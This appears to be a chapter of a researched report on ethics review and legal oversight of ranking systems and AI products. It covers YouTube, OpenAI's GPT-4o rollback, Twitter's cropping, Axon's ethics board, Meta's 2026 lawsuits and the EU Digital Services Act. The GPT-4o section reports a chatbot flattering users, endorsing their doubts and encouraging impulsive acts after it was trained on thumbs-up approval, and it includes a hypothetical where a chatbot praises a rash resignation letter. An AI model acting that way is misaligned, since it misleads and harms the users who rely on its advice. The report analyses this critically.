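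Demotion also seems to have affected other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) examined links on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of conspiracy videos of the kind YouTube had demoted declined on both sites. But Reddit users shared more videos from channels that specialised in conspiracy theories, perhaps because those channels had moved to milder material that escaped demotion. The study had no randomly chosen control group, so other events in early 2019 could explain part of either change.

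The more recent *MythTriage* (2025) covers only myths about opioid addiction. It followed YouTube's recommendations through five steps. The share of recommended videos that supported a myth fell from 4.9 per cent at the first step to 0.3 per cent at the fifth. For someone already watching such a video, however, the chance of being recommended another rose from 12.7 to 22.2 per cent. YouTube still recommends some harmful videos, but nobody measured this subject in the same way before 2019, so the figures do not show whether YouTube's policy has weakened.

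The change probably cost YouTube little money. In a later post, YouTube said that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so each viewing of one is a lost chance to sell an advertisement. If so, and if demoting tabloid-style videos did eventually raise watch time, Zunger's idea had a stronger commercial case than managers had assumed, and they could have tested it years earlier. We cannot tell from YouTube's account whether the company would have made the same change if watch time had fallen by 5 per cent.

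### GPT-4o and users' approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

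OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a failed launch review for a model update. In part of its training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the kinds of answer that score highly become more likely. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts, much as a platform chooses the weights in a value model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

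Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People who review a feed's ranking face the same difficulty when many small changes add up to a large one.

Before the launch, the update passed most of its automated evaluations, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it, but no test in the launch review measured it. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users.

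Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions. They launched the update, and OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training it. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it judged changes to its "meaningful social interactions" formula by the points the formula itself assigned.

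After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these changes have worked. If a later model flattered people less, better training could be the reason. The best evidence would be OpenAI stopping a launch because testers objected to a model that users liked.

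### How approval resembles engagement

Suppose a man shows a chatbot a furious resignation letter he wrote at midnight and asks whether to send it. The chatbot could suggest sleeping on it, but it praises his courage instead, and he gives that answer a thumbs-up. A few days later he may wish it had told him to wait, but he is unlikely to go back and change his rating.

OpenAI treats a user's thumbs-up as a sign of value and trains its model to earn more thumbs-ups. Similarly, a platform that ranks posts by predicted replies treats angry replies as a sign of value and promotes posts that attract them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a criticism that could also apply to such a platform.

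But approval and engagement can push a system in opposite directions. A feed may show someone more posts like one that infuriated them if they replied to it, whereas someone infuriated by a chatbot's answer will probably press thumbs-down, which makes such answers less likely. Training for approval therefore risks making a chatbot too agreeable, while ranking for engagement can make a feed too provocative. A thumbs-down is also a much more direct judgement than an angry reply, and OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong.

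The systems also differ in what they control. A feed arranges posts that other people have written, and one user's habits mostly affect that user's own feed. Reward signals change how the model writes for everyone who uses it, and OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A hostile post may have thousands of readers, while a flattering answer usually has one, though it can still affect other people, such as the man's employer, who may have to deal with the letter.

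### Twitter's image cropping

From 2018 Twitter used an algorithm to crop photographs for its timeline. The company had trained it on records of where people look in pictures, and it centred each crop on the spot it predicted would attract most attention. In autumn 2020, users began posting pictures to test it. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes an image containing both Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell that produced a preview showing McConnell.

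Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias so far. But it accepted that automatic cropping could cause harm, and promised to rely on it less and test it again.

Two members of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, Kyra Yee and Tao Tantipongpipat, carried out the new study with a colleague from another team. They joined pairs of randomly chosen pictures, each showing one person, and recorded which person the algorithm favoured. An unbiased algorithm would pick each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4 per cent departure from an even split in favour of white people over Black people. The departure was 7 per cent among women and 2 per cent among men.

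The study found that the algorithm favoured women by 8 per cent, although users had noticed crops that favoured men. Some users had also complained that it focused on women's bodies, but in a sample of 100 pictures of each sex, only about three were cropped away from the head, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt.

Twitter concluded that correcting these biases would not be enough, because even a perfectly balanced cropping algorithm would take away people's choice about how to present themselves, and that cropping was "a decision best made by people". Its phone apps began showing photographs of standard shapes in full, with a preview for the person posting.

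Twitter did change the product, but the study may not have caused the change. Twitter had promised to reduce automatic cropping before the new analysis, and started testing full photographs in March 2021, two months before it published the results. Users' complaints probably started the process, and the ethics team then gave the company a better reason to finish it. Twitter also didn't have to give up much. Cropping had let people see more tweets at a glance, but Twitter reported that users liked the larger photographs.

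The same ethics team also worked on a question much closer to Twitter's business. A study the company released in October 2021 found that its ranked timeline amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries examined. The study led to no change comparable to the end of automatic cropping. This may be partly because it did not establish why the difference arose, and no remedy was as obvious as showing images in full. Twitter cut the ethics team in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

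### Axon's advisory board

Axon's outside ethics board could only advise, but for several years the company often took its advice. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. It also says that Axon had sometimes rejected the board's advice.

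The board spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers, Axon's electric stun weapons. Axon wanted a small trial in which police would use the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls the trial would need.

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far more ambitious plan. Axon would install Taser-armed drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. Its ethics board had never considered this use. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

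Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project almost immediately. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes Smith as regretting that they left before the company could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product, so there had been no need to rush. Smith had announced the drone despite the board's vote, and Axon paused the project only after the members resigned, a form of pressure they could not use again.

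Axon replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executive vice-presidents. By September 2023, according to The Markup, the council had published no reports on Axon's website, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from it. Axon still hoped to develop armed drones, though it had not shipped any. That July it had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can stun people with noise.

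In November 2026 Axon announced a further $1.2 billion investment in the drone manufacturer Skydio, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The deal supports a programme that sends drones to emergencies, which does not require arming them. Even a successful objection at Axon could not bind its competitors, and another company has taken up the idea of drones that confront gunmen in schools. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that schools in three states planned to install them for the academic year that began in 2026.

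The board's earlier success also proved temporary. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that Axon had paused this work in 2019 because the technology was not ready. Friedman told the Associated Press that the company was now moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny (Associated Press, in the Daily Herald).

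A company may reasonably reconsider a six-year-old decision if the technology has improved, but the people who advised Axon to wait were no longer there to judge whether it had.

### Comparing the cases

| | Revenue at stake | Ease of removal or change | Reviewers' power to block | Publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's borderline videos | Little, by YouTube's account | Needed human raters and a new classifier | None; executives decided | Heavy criticism before the change | Demoted from 2019 |
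| GPT-4o update | No figure reported; users liked it in tests | The old version was back in about a day | Testers could advise against a launch | Users' feedback within days | Launched, then withdrawn |
| Twitter's cropping | No figure reported | Apps could show the whole photograph | None reported | Users tested it in public | Mostly dropped on phones in 2021 |
| Axon's facial recognition | Possible future sales | Not yet in its body cameras | Advice only | Named board that published reports | Held back in 2019; on trial in 2025 |
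| Axon's armed drone | Possible future sales | Not yet on sale | Advice only | Heavy criticism after the announcement | Paused in 2022; still an aim in 2023 |

These reviewers sometimes got the outcome they wanted, although none of them could veto the product in question. The cases therefore cannot show what a veto would achieve.

Most of the changes came amid publicity, and Axon's reversal within days of the resignations suggests that publicity mattered there. But the link between publicity and change may partly reflect which disputes outsiders hear about, as with those leaked from Meta.

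The effects of revenue and ease of removal are hard to separate. Twitter could easily stop cropping photographs, and probably lost little money by doing so. To tell which mattered more, one would need a profitable feature that was easy to remove, or an unprofitable one that was hard to remove. YouTube's borderline videos come closest to the second kind. YouTube acted on them even though finding them took years of work, but one example is not enough to establish a general rule.

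Most of the successful objections concerned features that were not central to the business, such as photo cropping and the tool for inferring people's emotions from their faces that Microsoft retired in 2022. YouTube changed its core recommendation system, but only for a small class of videos, and it kept ranking the rest largely by predicted viewing and satisfaction. OpenAI's rollback affected its main product, but it restored a version the company had been happy with a few days earlier. No review in these cases led a company to give up engagement or approval as a main goal.

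Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe YouTube's approach as standard practice. They write that companies deal with problems such as clickbait one at a time, often after the problems have spread, and start with those their own designers can see most easily.

Some problems are also much easier for outsiders to demonstrate. Anyone could test Twitter's cropping with two photographs, and a ChatGPT user could copy an absurdly flattering answer. But a user who suspects that a feed is making other people angrier cannot see their feeds, or what those feeds would have contained under another ranking. Researchers needed browser extensions and hundreds of volunteers to make that comparison on Twitter. This difficulty may be one reason companies face less pressure to change their core ranking than to fix a bad crop.

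## What courts and regulators require of ranking and review

Users cannot see what another ranking would have shown them, but a court can make a company hand over its tests comparing the two. A court can also force a product change, which none of the reviewers at YouTube, Twitter or Axon could do. Companies can overrule internal reviewers or close their team, but they have to obey a judge unless a higher court intervenes. But judges act only after somebody sues, often years after a launch, and the law covers far fewer harms than an ethics reviewer might consider.

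### New Mexico's child safety case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. According to IAPP, the state argued that Meta's engagement-optimised design was deceptive under consumer protection law and was also a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to reasonably clean air.

A jury heard the deception claim first. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who would not have used the platform if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

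Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court decided the nuisance claim himself in August. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air, arguing that a court could make the factory stop its emissions but could not close it or interfere with what it produced. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to rule against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The costs he described fell on families, schools, hospitals and police rather than on Meta.

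Biedscheid relied partly on an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, that 21 per cent of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies have not definitively established that social media causes such harm, but the judge found their analysis too restrictive. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in a 2023 survey of schoolchildren, but he could not adjust for those the survey did not record. His figure also covers all social media, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. The ruling determines what Meta owes New Mexico, but researchers can still reasonably disagree about the size of the effect.

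Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. He allowed five years, and reduced the sum further because other companies share the blame. For users under 18, Meta must also:

- stop most push notifications at night and during school hours
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them
- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, about three hours a day
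- keep its Teen Accounts protections, which it cannot weaken for five years without the agreement of the state or the court.

Meta had proposed many of these measures itself. The order makes them harder for Meta to abandon than voluntary policies such as its temporary ban on cosmetic surgery filters.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period stops running until the appeal ends.

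### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could ask users more often what they value, give safety more weight and measure value over longer periods. The judge cited this testimony when he found that Meta had designed its platforms to optimise engagement. But he granted no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

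He gave three reasons. The state's requests were too vague and aspirational for anyone to measure whether Meta was complying. They would have interfered unreasonably with the business, like putting a factory into receivership to reduce its smoke. They would also have changed how the platforms display posts, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

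*New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that New Mexico had also asked for an end to infinite scroll and autoplay. Biedscheid agreed that these features contribute to compulsive use, but refused the request for similar legal reasons and because Meta's competitors use them too. An order against Meta alone could damage its business without protecting teenagers who moved to another app. He thought legislators or the executive should make rules for the whole industry.

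Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim itself, because the claim was about the company's design choices, not particular posts. Meta is liable for some effects of a design that the judge would not order it to replace. Liability can still give a company a reason to change, but only if it costs more than the change. The $567 million is about 0.3 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, though New Mexico is one small state.

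The judge did restrict one kind of recommendation by barring Meta from suggesting teenagers' accounts to adults who have no connection to them. He considered such suggestions the most significant source of harm in grooming and sextortion, in which someone threatens to expose a victim's intimate images. This rule is much easier to check than an instruction to rank for well-being, and it does not change the order of posts. A court order to limit hostility in feeds would probably need to be equally specific, which is difficult because people disagree about what counts as hostile.

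Another court has been less receptive to the free speech argument, in Meta's challenge to California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which restricts personalised feeds for minors. The court refused to suspend the law, concluding that Meta was unlikely to show that its feeds are expressive. Meta disagreed and asked for an injunction while it appealed, according to MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026). The two courts faced different questions, since one was considering an order against a single company and the other a law that also binds its competitors. Even so, American law has not settled whether ranking is a form of speech.

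### The settlement with other states

On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California brought by four states, Meta announced a settlement with nearly all US states and territories. New Mexico and Florida did not join, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. A federal judge entered the judgment for 27 attorneys general the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). PPC Land reports that each state needs a consent judgment, which is a court-enforceable settlement, before it receives any guaranteed money.

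*Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) reports a settlement that will generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 am. Meta must also hide like counts by default and block certain cosmetic procedure filters. The settlement achieves part of what the outside experts Meta consulted about these filters could not.

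The settlement changes ranking less. Meta must let teenagers switch to a non-personalised chronological feed, but the engagement-based feed can remain the default. Few are likely to switch, judging by the low uptake of Instagram's optional break reminders. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objected that the settlement relies too much on parents and does not change the default algorithms that keep children on the platforms.

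An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states must both approve, will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can question staff and examine systems, raw data and internal documents, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. No outside adviser in the cases at Axon or Google had comparable access. But JURIST reports that the access covers only "nonprivileged" material, so Meta may be able to withhold confidential legal advice. That limit could matter a great deal if lawyers are as closely involved in sensitive research as former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn testified.

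Meta must draw up a plan to correct any "material weakness" the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. If teenagers could avoid the two-hour limit by opening a second account, that could well count as a material weakness, because the limit is one of the settlement's terms. Meta would probably not break any term by filling those two hours of the feed with angry arguments.

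The states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, which worried Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit. He welcomed the auditor but told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would be unlikely to see the data they need to judge how safe the platforms are. JURIST reports that there will be public summaries. These may show whether Meta kept to the terms, but outside researchers will need more detail to check the auditor's conclusions. Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, wanted the company to be required to show results, with someone independent measuring the harm young people experience.

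Even with these weaknesses, the states got more oversight than New Mexico did. Biedscheid had refused to appoint a monitor because the state's plan would have let the monitor decide which kinds of "pollution" to measure and how much was acceptable. Meta must instead file a progress report with his court twice a year. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that whistleblowers and others consider the auditor key to the settlement.

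About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta must also lengthen the night block and tighten the daily limit. This addresses a fear that ethics staff described in interviews, of losing ground to competitors. It may also help teenagers, since a student who logs off at midnight misses less if her friends have to log off too. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections, and its argument isn't wrong just because it has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals.

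The settlement leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In one individual case, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in March 2026 to a young woman known as K.G.M., who had testified that she became addicted to social media. Fox News' *Meta vows to 'aggressively' fight after landmark verdicts find tech giant liable* reports that the jury found Meta and Google liable for designing their products to addict young people. Meta said it would appeal.

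### When a stated value becomes a broken promise

A company usually has no legal duty to publish its values, but it can break the law by making untrue claims about them. New Mexico relied on this principle in a separate lawsuit over Facebook's public statements, which grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In that scandal, a political consulting firm obtained data from Facebook profiles to target advertisements. In September 2026 a jury found about 43.9 million violations of the same consumer protection law as in the child safety case.

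At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, about $570 each. He pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the statements concerned misinformation and hate speech as well as privacy. For example, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

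Mathew found that Facebook continued to make such promises after employees warned that it could not keep them. An internal warning gives managers a chance to correct the product or the promise. If they do neither, the warning can become evidence that they knew about the problem.

This could strengthen internal reviewers, because ethics staff have told researchers that managers respond more to legal risk than to moral argument. A reviewer who can show that a launch would make a specific published promise false, such as "We will tell you if an app misuses your data", has a legal argument even if no other law forbids the launch. She would have a much weaker case if the company had promised only to "bring people closer together", because American courts generally treat vague boasts as puffery, meaning claims that no reasonable person would rely on as fact.

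Companies may respond by making fewer specific promises. That would protect users from some deception but leave reviewers and outsiders with less to hold the company to.

Meta argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and that so large a fine would be unconstitutional. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The first objection has some force against the size of the penalty, since the 43.9 million violations cannot each have had a separate victim in a state of about two million people. The speech objection is weaker when a company makes factual claims about its own product. Meta expects to win on appeal, which the state's attorney general thinks could take three or four years.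 Mathew has yet to decide whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants.

### The European Union's Digital Services Act

In the American cases, plaintiffs had to prove past harm or deception. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for risks before anyone sues.

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess how their services, including their recommender systems, could contribute to serious risks. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, children, public health, people's mental well-being, civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them, which may include changing the ranking.

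A small change to the weight on replies would probably not count as critical. But the yearly assessment covers the whole service, so it could reveal the combined effect of many small changes. It also covers harms that the New Mexico order barely addresses. A feed that sets a town's residents against one another could plausibly damage civic discourse, even if every post is lawful and every user is an adult.

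Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operational staff. Its head reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. Compliance officers therefore have more independence than specialists in product teams, but they still work for the company, and the Act gives them no general veto over launches.

A platform can decline a recommendation from its yearly outside audit, but must explain why and say what it will do instead. It later publishes the audit report and risk assessment, though it can remove confidential information. The public therefore sees less than the auditor did, but still more than the American settlement seems to offer.

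Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version is only an option, like the chronological feed in the American settlement. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made the option too hard to use. Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when users moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to reach and to remember it for Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal.

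Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for its misleading blue check marks, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers. None of these concerned how X ranks posts. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok might have to change them. TikTok rejected the finding.

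The table sets out what each of these cases and laws means for ranking.

| | Legal basis | Effect on ranking | Outside oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico child safety case | Deception and public nuisance | Order of posts unchanged; no suggesting teenagers to unconnected adults | Reports to the court twice a year | $375 million verdict and $567 million judgment in 2026; Meta says it will appeal |
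| Settlement with other states | Consent judgments | Optional chronological feed for teenagers | Independent auditor | Federal judgment entered in August 2026 |
| New Mexico case on public statements | Deception | None so far | Judge has yet to rule on a monitor | $25 billion ordered in October 2026; Meta plans to appeal |
| Los Angeles case | Harmful product design | None; the jury awarded damages | None | $6 million verdict in March 2026; Meta said it would appeal |
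| Digital Services Act | EU law | Platforms must assess and reduce risks, and offer a feed without profiling | Yearly audit and the Commission | In force; first fine in December 2025 |

### Whether lawsuits discourage research into harm

Meta's own research helped New Mexico win. Biedscheid cited "Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 presentation that drew on nearly 80 internal studies and described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because their judgement and foresight are still developing. Witnesses also told him about an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like".

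A company lawyer could conclude from this that it is safer not to study harm. New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", and a study of harm is good evidence of knowledge, so without one, plaintiffs would have less to show a jury. Sattizahn's account of lawyers supervising sensitive research is consistent with this worry, as is the employee's message about what would happen if Project Mercury's results leaked. Neither shows that lawsuits have reduced the total amount of research, and outsiders cannot count studies that companies never started.

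But ignorance would be an unreliable defence. New Mexico also has a common law version of public nuisance that does not require knowledge, and Biedscheid found Meta liable under both versions. Much of the evidence he relied on came from doctors, teachers and state health surveys. If a company stopped its own research, doctors and teachers could still testify, and the company would be less able to challenge them with better data.

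The deception cases also punished Meta for what it told the public, and a company can avoid that liability by making its statements match its research. But a company that published a study showing harm and then left the product unchanged would give other plaintiffs strong evidence, even if it were safer from a charge of deception. Research is legally safest when managers are prepared to act on the results. Lawsuits may therefore lead companies to study problems they already intend to fix, such as late-night notifications, rather than the ranking that brings in users.

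Legislators could protect internal research from use in court, which might encourage more candid studies. But such a rule could have kept out the documents from which the public learned much of what it knows about Instagram's decisions on private accounts and like counts.

Compulsory research avoids this trade-off better. Under the Digital Services Act, a large platform breaks the law if it fails to look for serious risks, so it can no longer protect itself by not looking. But the company still chooses many of the methods and can ask narrow questions. Biedscheid's order reduces that control in one respect, by requiring Meta to keep its research data programmes open to qualified outsiders. University oversight boards will decide who qualifies and which projects have merit.
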